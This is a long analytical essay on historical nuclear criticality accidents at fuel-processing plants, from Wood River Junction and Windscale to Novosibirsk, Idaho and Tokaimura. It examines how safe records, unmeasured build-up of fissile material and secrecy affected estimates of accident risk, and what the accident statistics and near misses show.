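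At first operators washed the solvent by hand, shaking it with sodium carbonate solution in 11-litre bottles. This was tedious, and on 16 July, when an unusually large amount of solvent was waiting, a supervisor let an operator use a stirred tank instead, provided the uranium content did not exceed 800 parts per million. The tank was 457 mm wide and normally used to make up the carbonate solution. The operator told a colleague on another shift, and over the next eight days each of them washed the contents of 10 to 12 bottles in the tank. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method.

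On 23 July an evaporator broke down. While cleaning it, staff found a pipe blocked with uranium nitrate crystals and dissolved them with steam. They drained the solution, which contained 256 grams of uranium per litre, into bottles identical to those used for the solvent, and labelled the bottles correctly.

The next evening, an operator asked his supervisor whether he should wash some solvent. The supervisor said it was unnecessary, but the operator went ahead, perhaps because he needed an empty bottle. He took a bottle of the concentrated solution by mistake. Investigators later found its label on the floor near the cart he had used. He carried the bottle up to the third floor and poured it into the tank, which already contained 41 litres of carbonate solution. The tank went critical when the bottle was almost empty, and the burst threw out about a fifth of the tank's contents. The operator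 received about 10,000 rad (100 gray) and died 49 hours later.

A bottle of used solvent contained at most about 10 grams of uranium, while the one he poured contained about 2.8 kg. All the bottles the two men had washed in the tank would together have contained less than a tenth of that. Those washes were safe because a solution that dilute cannot go critical in a tank of any size, but they were no test of what would happen if somebody picked up the wrong bottle.

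The old method had protected against that mistake, whether or not anyone realised it. The bottles were 127 mm across, and a cylinder of uranium solution 137 mm across is safe at any concentration. If an operator had shaken the concentrated solution with carbonate in one of the bottles, the solution would have stayed subcritical. Moving the work to the wide tank did not make treating the solvent dangerous, but it made mistaking concentrated solution for solvent deadly.

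Ninety minutes after the accident, the plant superintendent went up to the tank and switched off the stirrer, which had been keeping the solution subcritical. As the whirlpool in the liquid subsided, the solution changed shape and went critical again. The superintendent and the shift supervisor received about 60 and 100 rad, and neither knew there had been a second excursion until their dose estimates came back higher than expected.

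### Electrostal, 3 November 1965

The fuel plant at Electrostal in Russia converted uranium hexafluoride into oxide powder. From September 1964 to October 1965 it processed uranium enriched to 2 per cent. It then stopped for three days of cleaning. On 22 October it restarted with uranium enriched to 6.5 per cent, for two new power reactors, and the accident happened twelve days later.

A vacuum system moved the oxide powder from one hopper to another, and two cloth filters were supposed to keep it out of the vacuum pump. After the restart, one filter was missing and the other was loose. Powder leaked past them into a water-filled vessel 650 mm wide, which went critical as the powder settled to the bottom. Nobody was seriously exposed. The vessel contained 56 kg of uranium, including 3.65 kg of uranium-235.

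At 2 per cent enrichment, the same leak would have brought in only about 1.1 kg of uranium-235. That material would also have been harder to make critical, because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Even if filters had sometimes leaked during the previous year, the plant could easily have had no accident. That year of operation was therefore weak evidence that the filters were good enough for the new material.

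The staff knew that the new uranium was more dangerous and had planned to add a third filter for that reason, but they restarted production before installing it. They also took no samples of the vacuum system's water after the restart, although the rules required one every shift and results usually came back within an hour and a half.

### Safe records from a different arrangement

In each case, people had good evidence that one arrangement was safe and then worked with another.

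| Accident | What had been safe | What changed | When the accident came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokaimura | One batch in a bucket | Seven batches in a wide tank | Second day |
| Wood River Junction | Dilute solution in a wide tank | Concentrated solution in the same tank | First bottle |
| Electrostal | Uranium at 2 per cent | Uranium at 6.5 per cent | Twelfth day |

People could learn little about the new arrangement from the old record because the change affected k itself. A worker who has filled 400 buckets has probably become better at it, but that skill has no effect on how many neutrons escape from a tank. The changes also looked minor to the people making them, who were still pouring the same kind of liquid or running the same hoppers, and often found the work easier.

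It is harder to show that people reasoned from the old record to the new arrangement. The clearest evidence is the Japanese regulator's decision in 1997, and the French account of the Tokaimura crew, who applied what they knew about 5 per cent uranium, is also fairly strong. At Wood River Junction the operator took the wrong bottle, and nothing suggests he was thinking about his earlier washes. At Electrostal the planned third filter shows staff did not think the previous year had settled the question.

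### Whether rule-breaking explains the accidents

Many investigators of the Tokaimura accident saw broken rules as the main cause. The IAEA attributed the accident mainly to "human error and serious breaches of safety principles". The chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission's committee called it a simple accident in itself, since its direct cause was a violation of procedure. A year later, Hesse (2000) noted in *CNIC Report lights up the dark side of Japan's nuclear power industry* that the official version still blamed human error.

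Keeping to the 2.4 kg limit would have prevented the Tokaimura accident by a wide margin, even in the wrong tank. Reading the label would have prevented the one at Wood River Junction, and a water sample would probably have given warning at Electrostal. According to the NRC, company spokesmen told the media that JCO had not submitted its revised procedure because it knew the regulator would refuse it, so management was not merely misled by a good record. The company had recently laid off about a third of its staff and was under pressure to deliver the order on time.

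JCO had been breaking the rules for years before anyone was hurt, so rule-breaking alone does not explain why the accident happened in 1999 and not in 1996. The earlier shortcuts had kept either a small mass or a narrow vessel, but the last one kept neither. Nobody on the crew could have learned the importance of this from the earlier shortcuts, because all of them had turned out well.

JCO officials told the American visitors that workers learned the mass limits but not the consequences of criticality. When a worker knows only the limit, exceeding it three times in a day without any effect makes it look like a formality. The Japanese committee named a lack of awareness of the risk as the underlying cause, though its chairman described the direct cause as simple.

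The IAEA found that periodic inspection did not seem to be legally required for plants of this type, so the regulator's mistake in declining to inspect JCO broke no rule.

Broken rules and simple mistakes are probably enough to explain the accidents at Wood River Junction and Electrostal. At Tokaimura they explain how the uranium got into the tank, but the earlier years without an accident help explain why neither the crew nor the regulator expected that to be dangerous.

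JAERI officials asked the American visitors how far a plant must prepare for workers who follow no rules at all. The visitors replied that workers need to understand why the limits exist. They also recommended against classifying a criticality accident as incredible if that conclusion depends heavily on what workers do. One American fuel plant already needed the NRC's approval before restarting any process that had been idle for more than two years, which guarded against relying on an old record.

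## Plant accidents after years of unseen build-up

At Tokaimura and Wood River Junction, changes in the work led to the accidents. At other plants, the crew kept to the same routine in the same vessels, but the system still moved towards criticality because a quantity nobody was measuring kept changing, such as the amount of uranium that had settled in a tank or the amount of water that had leaked into a chemical.

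No one could have seen this drift in the accident record. But each of these plants contained physical evidence of it, which people could have measured or investigated and did not.

### Novosibirsk, 15 May 1997

A plant at Novosibirsk in Siberia made fuel rods from aluminium and highly enriched uranium dioxide. Before sealing the rods in their cladding, workers etched them by dipping each batch in sodium hydroxide, water and nitric acid. The used liquid drained into a narrow collection vessel, and a pump sent it through about 100 metres of pipe to two tall, thin receiver tanks. The plant ran this process up to 300 times a year and had standardised it 13 years before the accident. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, staff controlled the number of rods in a batch, the temperature, the strength of the chemicals and the time in each bath.

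Each batch of rods lost a little uranium dioxide, some of which settled in the receiver tanks and hardened into a crust. The building had no means of measuring uranium in the used liquid, because every vessel after the baths was supposed to have favourable geometry. The annual stocktaking treated the whole building as a single unit, so the small loss from each batch did not show up.

The receiver tanks were 3.5 metres high, 2 metres long and, by design, 100 mm thick. That is more than twice the safe thickness for a highly enriched solution with water against its sides, so steel sheets kept people and objects away from the walls. The tanks were approved for uranium enriched to at most 36 per cent. In about 1986 the plant switched to 90 per cent without consulting the nuclear regulator. The change was like the one at Electrostal, but this plant ran for another eleven years before its accident.

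In 1996 staff opened the collection vessel and found a solid deposit of 5.5 kg, about 69 per cent of it uranium. Some of the uranium was only 36 per cent enriched, so the deposit had been forming for at least ten years. Staff gradually dissolved it with nitric acid. The same liquid went on to the receiver tanks, but nobody looked for deposits in them. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the plant's criticality limits, which did not require staff to check the tanks for uranium.

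On 15 May 1997 an operator pumped another load of used liquid to the tanks, and at 10:55 the criticality alarm sounded. Staff pumped in a boric acid solution, but the reaction restarted five times over the next day as uranium particles settled towards the bottom. The reaction stopped for good only when they circulated a concentrated lithium chloride solution through the tanks. Nobody received a significant dose.

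The result puzzled the investigators at first because the liquid contained about 7.8 kg of uranium, while according to the design calculations the two tanks would need more than 100 kg of uranium-235 to go critical. Much of the missing uranium was in the crust. Staff eventually recovered 24.4 kg of uranium with an average enrichment of 70 per cent, or about 17 kg of uranium-235. If all of it was originally either 36 or 90 per cent enriched, about 9 kg dated from before the switch and 15 kg from after it. At 300 transfers a year, the 15 kg built up at only about 5 grams per transfer.

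The tanks also bulged, which reduced the safety margin. They were as much as 132 mm thick in places and averaged about 117 mm where the uranium lay. Vargo (1999), in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, calls the bulges a manufacturing defect. McLaughlin and colleagues say the cause is unknown but suspect that the walls deformed gradually over many years. Their account is probably better, because they had help from the plant's own specialists, while Vargo worked from notes of a training course held three months after the accident. If the walls did deform gradually, the tanks were bulging while uranium built up in them, and nobody was measuring either change.

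Samples of the liquid entering and leaving the tanks could have shown that uranium was staying behind. Opening the tanks, as staff had opened the collection vessel, would have shown it directly. The bulges would have been even easier to detect. After the accident, investigators built a device that measured the thickness of the tanks to within about 3 per cent, and the worst bulge was 32 per cent over the design thickness.

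McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the plant had become complacent about favourable geometry. Staff had no reason to measure the uranium as long as the shape was safe, but they did not check the shape. The plant may have made as many as 3,900 transfers in 13 years. Anyone who counted them as successes would have become more confident as the crust thickened.

### Windscale, 24 August 1970

A plant at the Windscale works in England recovered plutonium from scrap. Each 50-litre batch of solution contained about 300 grams of plutonium, roughly half the minimum critical mass. At 6 to 7 grams per litre, the solution was also too dilute to go critical in any quantity.

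Suction lifted each batch into a transfer vessel about 60 cm across. When the vacuum broke, the liquid drained to the next vessel through a U-shaped pipe 7.6 metres deep. The liquid in the pipe sealed the vacuum and stopped contamination from flowing back.

At some point an oily solvent, a mixture of tributyl phosphate and kerosene, got into the transfer vessel. The plant used this solvent elsewhere to extract plutonium from watery solutions. It was less dense than the batches (0.96 grams per millilitre against 1.3), so it floated on top of each one and stayed behind when the batch drained. To drain out, the solvent would have had to push the heavier liquid out of the far side of the U. Since 7.6 metres of that liquid balances 10.3 metres of solvent, the solvent could have risen about 2.7 metres above the outlet before any of it got round the bend. About 40 litres collected in a vessel that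 staff believed was empty between transfers.

Every batch now fell through the solvent and left some plutonium in it. Eventually the solvent held 55 grams of plutonium per litre, about eight times the concentration in the batches, and more than 2 kg in all. Daniels, Howells and Hughes, in *Criticality Incident*, the first account from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, estimated that the last batch had added as little as 30 grams. They reported that the investigation had found no breach of the plant's criticality rules.

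Even then, the vessel was critical for only a few seconds. Engineers built a transparent copy and watched what the liquids did. The values of k below are approximate and are converted from McLaughlin and colleagues' reactivity estimates, which are in dollars.

| Stage of a transfer | What the liquids do | k |
|---|---|---|
| Filling, about 4 minutes | The incoming jet makes a hole in the solvent and stirs up an emulsion beneath it | 0.99 |
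| Just after the flow stops | The hole closes, but the emulsion is still there | Just above 1 |
| 5 to 10 seconds later | The emulsion has separated | 0.97 to 0.98 |

The emulsion was a layer of mixed droplets about 5 cm thick. Its collapse ended the excursion after about 10¹⁵ fissions, too few for heat or gas bubbles to have stopped it. The two men in the building received doses of 2 rad or less.

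Later simulations support this explanation. Daniels, Williams and Eaton (2024), in *Steady-state analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident*, found that a vessel with 39 litres of solvent would go critical once the emulsion was 6.5 cm thick. In their companion paper, *Transient analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident*, the simulation closest to the real excursion had 39.75 litres of solvent and an emulsion 5.4 cm thick. The size of the excursion depended mainly on the solvent volume and the emulsion thickness, which plant staff were not measuring.

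McLaughlin and colleagues estimate from the solvent's chemical decay that it had been there for several months to perhaps two years before the accident, while Evans (1984), in *A Review of Criticality Incidents Within the European Community*, thinks it was probably several years. The plutonium may have built up in it much faster. Evans reports calculations that as few as 18 batches could have brought the solvent to 55 grams per litre. The plant was transferring batch 36 when the alarm sounded, only ten days after it had resumed work. It used two transfer vessels, so if they alternated, this was the eighteenth batch through the one that went critical.

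Staff periodically washed out the plant with nitric acid, most recently that April. The acid probably removed plutonium from the solvent but left the solvent in place. The plutonium concentration may therefore have risen and fallen several times before 1970 without reaching the critical point. The washes may have prevented an earlier accident without anyone knowing.

Evans, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, wrote that there had been "no evidence from 15 years of plant operation" that solvent could build up in this way. This fairly describes what people knew, although the plant had been recovering scrap for only six of those years. But the plant did contain physical evidence of build-up. Investigators found 7 litres of solvent, with 45 grams of plutonium per litre, in the other transfer vessel on the same line. They drained another 12 litres, with much less plutonium, from a U-shaped pipe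 on a second production line that had been shut down for a considerable time.

Draining those pipes from time to time would have exposed the problem. Comparing each batch before and after the transfer vessel might have too, since a loss of 30 grams from the last batch would have lowered its concentration by about a tenth. A neutron counter outside the vessel might also have worked, because plutonium emits some neutrons and the solution would have multiplied them. The plant later fitted drains to the pipes and neutron monitors to every vessel whose shape did not by itself prevent criticality.

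After the alarm, the staff took some time to work out what had happened. They knew an ordinary batch could not have gone critical and feared the vessel held tens of kilograms of solid plutonium, which any disturbance might make critical again. They cut a hole in the concrete roof, looked inside with a fibre-optic viewer and siphoned out the liquid a couple of litres at a time.

### Idaho, 17 October 1978

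The Idaho Chemical Processing Plant recovered highly enriched uranium from used reactor fuel. In one tall column, a solvent took up the uranium and left most of the radioactive waste behind in water. In the next column, a fresh stream of water washed the remaining waste out of the solvent.

The wash water contained aluminium nitrate, normally at 0.75 molar (moles per litre), which kept the uranium in the solvent. *ICPP Criticality Event of October 17, 1978* (1980), an article adapted from the official investigation, reports that with aluminium nitrate at 1 molar, uranium was about 13 times as concentrated in the solvent as in the water, but only 1.2 times at 0.5 molar. With no aluminium nitrate, nearly all the uranium moved into the water.

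In September 1978 a valve began leaking water into the 13,400-litre tank where staff prepared the aluminium nitrate solution. Investigators later calculated how the solution's concentration had fallen.

| Date in 1978 | Aluminium nitrate in the make-up tank |
|---|---|
| 16 September | 0.70 molar |
| 23 September | 0.56 molar |
| 27 September | 0.43 molar |
| 4 October | 0.25 molar |
| 14 October | 0.10 molar |
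| 17 October | 0.08 molar |

As the solution weakened, the wash water carried more and more uranium out of the solvent. The plant recycled that water, which took the uranium back into the first column instead of letting it move on. The second column normally held slightly less than 1 kg of uranium. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that it held about 10 kg on the night of the accident. A second account, filed with the 1980 article, suggests closer to 6 kg, which is still several times the normal amount.

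The dilution took place over a month, but the uranium probably built up mostly at the end of that period. The process was idle from 29 September to 13 October because of evaporator trouble. When running, it took in about 450 grams of uranium an hour, so even an extra 9 kg was only about twenty hours' supply. Idaho National Laboratory's site history, *Proving the Principle*, instead describes the uranium as accumulating over the month.

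Staff had several ways to notice the weak solution, and all of them failed.

| Check | Condition before the accident |
|---|---|
| Density alarm on the make-up tank | Broken |
| Density recorder and alarm on the feed tank | On the plant's drawings, but missing from the tank |
| Level recorder on the make-up tank | Out of paper from 29 September |
| Sampling of the feed tank before use | Required, but staff did not do it |
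| Operating procedure on the plant floor | An old version without the sampling requirement |

Staff took a sample on 27 September, but the aluminium nitrate result, 0.47 molar, became available only after the accident. Because of the leak, staff also drew more solution from the make-up tank than it should have contained, and nobody noticed.

Of these checks, a density reading or a sample would have shown the problem at once, and the official investigation concluded that the required sampling would have prevented the accident. The level recorder might not have helped even with paper in it, because the leak was so slow that someone would have had to examine several days of the chart together to see the level rising.

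At about 18:30 on 17 October, operators refilled the feed tank with 0.08 molar solution. By about 20:00 an operator was having trouble controlling the second column. According to the investigators' reconstruction, the solution at the base of the column went critical at about 20:15, exceeding the threshold by only 0.6 cents. At that level the power took more than half an hour to grow by a factor of 2.7, and the slight warming of the liquid largely offset the effect of the additional uranium coming in. The column stayed in this state for about 25 minutes without anyone knowing it had passed the threshold.

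The operator then lowered a pressure setting to steady the column. This drew more concentrated solution down into the base and probably brought it close to or past prompt critical. Radiation alarms began going off at about 20:40. The accident produced about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ fissions, some 2,700 times as many as at Windscale, but thick shielding protected everyone.

The plant had gone nearly eighteen years without a criticality accident. Idaho National Laboratory describes two earlier ones there, in 1959 and 1961, both after air drove or siphoned uranium solution from a narrow vessel into a wide one. Managers responded with new valves, limits on air pressure and other changes. The years without an accident were some evidence that these measures worked, but no evidence about whether the aluminium nitrate was strong enough.

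A 1974 safety review identified the danger of a dilute wash solution, but it wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the flow of solution to stop, and it relied on instruments to give warning. By 1978 the working safeguards no longer matched those in the review. The operators had also become much less experienced over the previous two years. Almost all the supervisors and managers whom investigators interviewed knew that staff were not following procedures.

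After the accident, the plant installed duplicate sensors and automatic safety controls. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the plant also introduced new operating limits and sampling rules.

### Whether the missed signs are only obvious in hindsight

Plants have thousands of quantities that might drift, and no crew can watch them all, though after an accident it is easy to pick out the one that somebody should have measured.

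This is a reasonable defence of the Windscale staff, who did not know the vessel contained any solvent. McLaughlin and colleagues cite the case to show how impractical it is to calculate the probability of such accidents. A similar accident had happened in December 1963 at the Siberian Chemical Combine in Russia. Vargo describes how solvent overflowed into a vacuum trap that nobody could see into, and slowly took up uranium until it held 33 grams per litre. But the British could hardly have learned from that accident, which entered the Los Alamos catalogue only in 2000.

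The defence is much weaker for Idaho, where the plant had identified the danger and specified the measurement four years earlier. Nobody seems to have predicted the crust at Novosibirsk, but after its discovery in 1996 it was easy to suspect that the next vessels along the same pipe might contain one too.

Some checks can also detect a build-up whose cause nobody has identified. In all three plants, more fissile material was entering a vessel than leaving it, so carefully comparing the two amounts could have revealed the build-up, whether the cause was crust, solvent or weak aluminium nitrate. The comparison has to cover a small enough part of the plant for the difference to stand out. At Novosibirsk, a loss of 5 grams per transfer came to about 1.5 kg a year, which would have been conspicuous in an account for the two tanks alone but was too small to notice in the account for the whole building.

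Uranium accounts are reliable only if the measurements behind them are accurate. At the Mayak plant in the Urals in 1957, about 3.4 kg of uranium compound collected in a vessel 50 cm across until it went critical. One operator died 12 days later, and five other people developed radiation sickness. Vargo lists errors in the uranium accounts among the causes, and also notes that nobody cleaned out the equipment regularly. Regular cleaning would have removed the build-up even if the accounts were wrong.

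## What the accident counts show over time

Fifteen of the 22 known process accidents happened between 1957 and 1965, and nobody has reported one since the accident at Tokaimura in 1999. The dates in the table come from the catalogue by McLaughlin and colleagues.

| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain and Japan | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
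| 1953–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 2000–2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the peak, Soviet plants averaged one accident a year and American plants nearly one, with all six American accidents between June 1958 and July 1964. After 1965 the world rate was roughly a tenth of what it had been. Choosing the periods after seeing the dates exaggerates the contrast, but not by enough to matter here. If the 21 accidents from 1957 to 1999 had been spread randomly over those 43 years, the chance of 15 or more in the first nine years would have been about one in a million.

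### Why the rate rose and then fell

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the rise to production growing faster than attention to criticality safety. For about a decade, plants had little fissile material and worked with it on a small scale, but production then increased greatly.

The absence of known process accidents before 1953 owed little to careful practice. When Mayak had the first one, in March of that year, the building had no criticality alarm, the operators had no training in criticality, and a staff physicist looked after the subject part-time. Staff were ignoring the limit of 500 grams of plutonium per vessel and using vessels that the rules required them to keep empty.

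McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the fall in accidents to better vessels, specialist staff, published data, formal standards and more interest from senior managers. The evidence is most concrete for the vessels. Before 1953 nearly all Soviet process vessels had unfavourable geometry, because wide vessels allowed more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. One Mayak building replaced about 94 per cent of its process equipment in the two or three years after an accident in December 1965. The timing of these replacements fits the drop in the Soviet count.

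In the United States, the accidents of 1958 to 1964 led every major organisation that processed fissile material to set up a criticality safety staff, according to a paper in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), a Los Alamos training manual. The first compilations of critical masses appeared in the late 1950s and the first national standards in the mid-1960s. The NCSD Education Committee also cites more rigorous hazard assessment, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons between plants.

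Better data may have mattered less than the other changes. In a 1973 lecture in the same manual, the Los Alamos safety engineer Roy Reider argued that physicists had understood the theory before anyone had enough material for an accident, and that no accident had happened because people lacked this knowledge. McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found no process accident that resulted from an analyst's faulty calculation or involved new physics. The handbooks may still have helped by bringing the laboratories' knowledge to the people running the plants.

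Some of the fall may also reflect lower output. Most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when managers put production first, and the counts are per year, not per tonne of material. American plants could not have learned from the Soviet accidents, which were secret, yet the two countries' accident rates rose and fell at about the same time. Each industry may have learned from its own accidents, or the arms race may have led both to rush production and then slow it at about the same time. The counts alone cannot separate these explanations, though the replacement of the vessels is hard to dismiss as a cause.

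### What the quiet first decade could have told anyone

Statisticians have a simple way to read a record with no accidents in it. Suppose accidents happen at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in T years is then

P(none) = e^(−λT)

If accidents happen at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of having none in T years falls to 5 per cent when λT is almost exactly 3. A record of T years without an accident therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/T on the rate, a result known as the rule of three. Ten years without an accident give a bound of 0.3 a year, or about one accident every three years.

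The rate from 1957 to 1965 was more than five times that bound, which bad luck cannot explain. At a true rate of 0.3 accidents a year, plants would have had 2.7 on average in those nine years, and the chance of 15 or more would have been less than one in a million.

American plants had an even longer quiet period. Hugh Paxton's history in Schlesser's manual dates the first plutonium processing at Hanford, in Washington state, to early 1945, more than 13 years before the first American process accident. By the rule of three, those years give an upper bound on the accident rate of about 0.23 a year, but American plants then had six accidents in six years.

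The arithmetic was right both times, but it assumes a constant rate, and the plants were changing. The bound of 0.3 accidents a year applies to a year of the work that plants were doing in the first decade. If they later did six times as much of the same work, at the same risk per task, the bound would rise to 1.8 accidents a year, slightly more than happened. Growth alone could therefore explain why the bound failed. Plants had also taken on new kinds of work, for which the early record gave no bound.

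A manager in 1956 could have corrected for growth, since production plans were known inside the industry. Multiplying the bound on the accident rate by the planned increase in output would have shown that the record of the quiet years did not rule out an accident every year at the higher output. Correcting for new kinds of work would have been much harder, because nobody could say how much riskier an unfamiliar process was than a familiar one.

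### The years since Tokaimura

The count of process accidents has not changed for 27 years. The NCSD Education Committee reported 22 in both 2006 and 2020. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS hosts webinar on criticality safety standards* (2026), an account of a talk by Bowen, gives the same total, with Tokaimura still the most recent.

If accidents had continued at the 1966–1999 rate of six in 34 years, about 4.8 would have happened since. The chance of none would be e^(−4.8), or a little under 1 per cent.

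That figure depends on knowing the old rate exactly, but the rate is estimated from only six accidents. A fairer test uses the whole 61 years from 1966 to 2026. If the rate never changed, each accident was equally likely to fall anywhere in that time, and the chance that all six fell in the first 34 years is (34/61)⁶, about 3 per cent. So the rate has probably fallen again since the 1990s, but the evidence is much weaker than for the fall in the 1960s.

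The rate may also have fallen well before 1999. Only two accidents happened between 1979 and 1999. At that rate, we would expect about 2.6 more by now, and the chance of having none would be about 8 per cent, so the absence of accidents since then is not especially surprising.

There was an earlier long gap between accidents, from December 1978 to May 1997. Someone with the full record could have done the same calculation at the start of 1997. There were four accidents in the 13 years from 1966 to 1978. If the rate had stayed the same, about 5.5 would have been expected in the next 18 years, and the chance of none was about 0.4 per cent. It would have been correct to conclude that the rate had fallen, but accidents at Novosibirsk and Tokaimura still followed before the end of 1999.

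By the rule of three, 27 years without an accident are still compatible with a rate of one every nine years.

### Accidents missing from the record

All these figures depend on plants reporting their accidents, and for decades most of the accidents were secret. The 1989 edition of the Los Alamos catalogue, which David Smith revised, listed eight process accidents. Twenty had happened by then, and the other twelve were all Soviet. Smith did list one Soviet laboratory accident, from 1953 or 1954, but could not give its cause or the material involved.

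The secret accidents changed the totals more than the trend. Including them makes the number of accidents two and a half times the published figure and raises the number of deaths from two to seven. But ten of the twelve happened before 1966, so they followed much the same pattern over time as the American accidents. Smith concluded that accidents had become about ten times less frequent, and the Soviet data later supported that.

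Smith's catalogue was more misleading about the kinds of accident that could happen, because all eight accidents in it involved solutions. In *Process criticality accident likelihoods, consequences and emergency planning* (1992), McLaughlin, later the lead author of the 2000 catalogue, inferred that accidents with other forms of material were even less likely. He argued that with reasonable controls, plants could make an accident with solid metal so unlikely as to be incredible. But plutonium ingots had gone critical at the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1978, after two operators moved them in the wrong order. One metal accident in 22 still supports McLaughlin's view that such accidents are less likely than accidents with solutions, but is harder to reconcile with treating them as incredible.

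It would not have been physically difficult for a plant to hide an accident since 1999. Only one of the 22 accidents left measurable fission products outside the plant boundary, and their levels were only slightly above natural ones. All the reported process accidents happened in four countries, but several other countries also process fissile material, some of them in secret and for weapons.

One way to allow for this is to assume that reporting has been no better since 1999 than it was before. Four of the six accidents from 1966 to 1999 (Windscale, Idaho, Novosibirsk and Tokaimura) became known abroad within a few years. At that rate of four in 34 years, outsiders would have expected to hear of about 3.2 more by now, and the chance of hearing of none is about 4 per cent. Secrecy at the earlier level therefore weakens the evidence that accidents have become less frequent, but does not eliminate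 it. Greater secrecy could, but Russia, which had most of the hidden accidents, has since helped to publish them.

### Whether near misses can fill the silence

Plants have far more near misses than accidents, and Reider thought near misses were a better guide to the current risk. He considered the accident record too small for any statistical analysis and called near misses "powerful tools in accident prevention".

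His example came from a plant that processed enriched uranium, where a supervisor noticed that an employee had put a pail under a leaking joint. The pipes were too narrow for the solution to go critical, but the pail was wide enough, and it was filling up. The supervisor immediately posted a rule that leaks must drip on the floor, where the liquid would spread into a thin layer.

A spill on 6 March 2006 at Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for the US Navy, showed the limits of relying on the floor to keep leaked solution safe. World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* describes how 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into a glovebox during a transfer, more than six times the 5.5 litres that would be safe in a vessel of any shape. Workers had recently moved the glovebox and had not resealed it properly, so the solution ran out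 onto the floor. Nobody had put controls on a nearby elevator pit where solution might collect.

The NRC concluded that the transfer had involved more than enough solution for a critical mass in either the glovebox or the pit. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive, reproduces the NRC's finding that an accident would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death. *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*, a press report reposted by the watchdog group TMIA, quotes a letter in which members of Congress wrote that the outcome seemed to have been "merely a matter of luck".

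A company spokesman replied that the elevator was a dumbwaiter, much smaller than a passenger lift. But a smaller pit could be more dangerous, because the same volume of solution would lie deeper in it. In a pit of one square metre, 35 litres would be 3.5 cm deep, which is within the safe thickness of 4.4 cm for a layer of solution. In a pit half that size, it would be 7 cm deep, which exceeds the safe thickness.

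The public learned of the spill more than a year later. Under a 2004 agreement, the NRC marked its correspondence with the company "official use only" because of the naval work. NRC staff included the spill in an annual report to Congress in April 2007. Erwin shows that secrecy about criticality hazards continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, though an accident that injured workers would have been harder to keep quiet.

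Ten years later, Westinghouse found more uranium than the permitted mass in a scrubber that cleaned exhaust air at its fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. The uranium was less enriched than at Erwin and had built up slowly, much like the unseen deposits at Novosibirsk. The accident count lists no accidents at either American plant for those years.

But near misses are hard to turn into a rate. The number reported depends on what a regulator requires and what staff are willing to admit. Reider complained that overreactions by the authorities discouraged people from reporting even trivial mishaps. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one fatal accident partly on a supervisor's eagerness to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. Reports may therefore rise because a plant has become more dangerous or because its staff are more willing to report mishaps.

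Plants may also use their safe record to judge a near miss, even though the near miss should cast doubt on that record. One plant reported to the NRC a possible failure in safety equipment on a process column. A spill from the full column could have released 43 times the minimum critical mass. The plant rated the safety significance as very low, partly for the good reason that the system was shut down and empty, but also partly because the failure "has not occurred since startup of the operation in 1999". It also noted that an accident would have required a second unlikely event.

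Near misses can show which safeguards failed and which held. At Erwin, the glovebox failed, leaving only a floor with a pit in it. This information is useful even though nobody can say how many such spills would lead to one accident.

### Attempts to calculate the probability directly

Engineers could also try to calculate the chance of an accident from the design of a process rather than from past accidents. In this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the chance of each step and multiply those chances together. McLaughlin was sceptical of using it for plants where people work by hand, because the data on human error are so poor. He also cited the Windscale accident, which experts could not at first explain even after it had happened.

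Los Alamos tried the method anyway, in 1988 and 1989, on one of the hundreds of operations in its plutonium facility. Schlesser's manual includes McLaughlin's account of the trial. Outside specialists and laboratory staff chose a process for leaching plutonium from ash, which they judged riskier than most. In their imagined accident, the glovebox contained far too much plutonium, a chemical explosion broke the vessels, the solution collected in a deep well under the glovebox, and more liquid then flowed in.

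The most important sequence had eleven factors, including a 0.1 chance that reactive material was present, 0.03 that an operator added it too quickly, 0.05 that plutonium in the well went undetected and 0.01 that water got in. The product of all eleven is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year for a 50-hour week. This sequence made up about 35 per cent of the total, which was slightly less than one accident in a million years.

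Multiplying many rough guesses makes the result very sensitive to error. Eight of the eleven factors were 0.3 or lower. If each of those eight should have been twice as high, the true figure for that sequence would be 256 times higher, or about one accident in 20,000 years. The multiplication is also valid only if each factor accounts for the steps before it. A poorly supervised crew might add material too quickly, keep too much plutonium in the glovebox and fail to check the well, so several factors could rise together.

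McLaughlin thought the exercise had some value, because it made people look for weak links, and it turned up none that the staff had missed. But he advised against using it more widely. Each study cost about $20,000 plus staff time, and a study of the whole facility might have cost a few million dollars. He worried that low probability estimates would make people complacent, and that if a regulator demanded a particular probability, people would find a way to produce it. He also expected the results to be out of date within a few years.

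In 2013, Los Alamos paused work in the same plutonium facility because of weaknesses in its criticality safety programme. The pause does not refute the 1989 estimate, which covered only one operation. McLaughlin had expected the improved accident record to last only as long as managers remained committed to safety and kept a dedicated criticality staff, but the fault tree did not include the loss of that commitment or staff.

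The method still has supporters. Bowen gave his 2026 talk to an American Nuclear Society committee that promotes decisions based on estimates of risk. According to the talk, the root cause of all 22 accidents was human error, which is the part of the calculation with the poorest data.

### New plants for more enriched fuel

The low accident count since 1999 may be a poor guide to the next few years, because the industry is changing again. Several new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 5 to 20 per cent uranium-235, more than ordinary reactor fuel does. Companies are building plants to make it.

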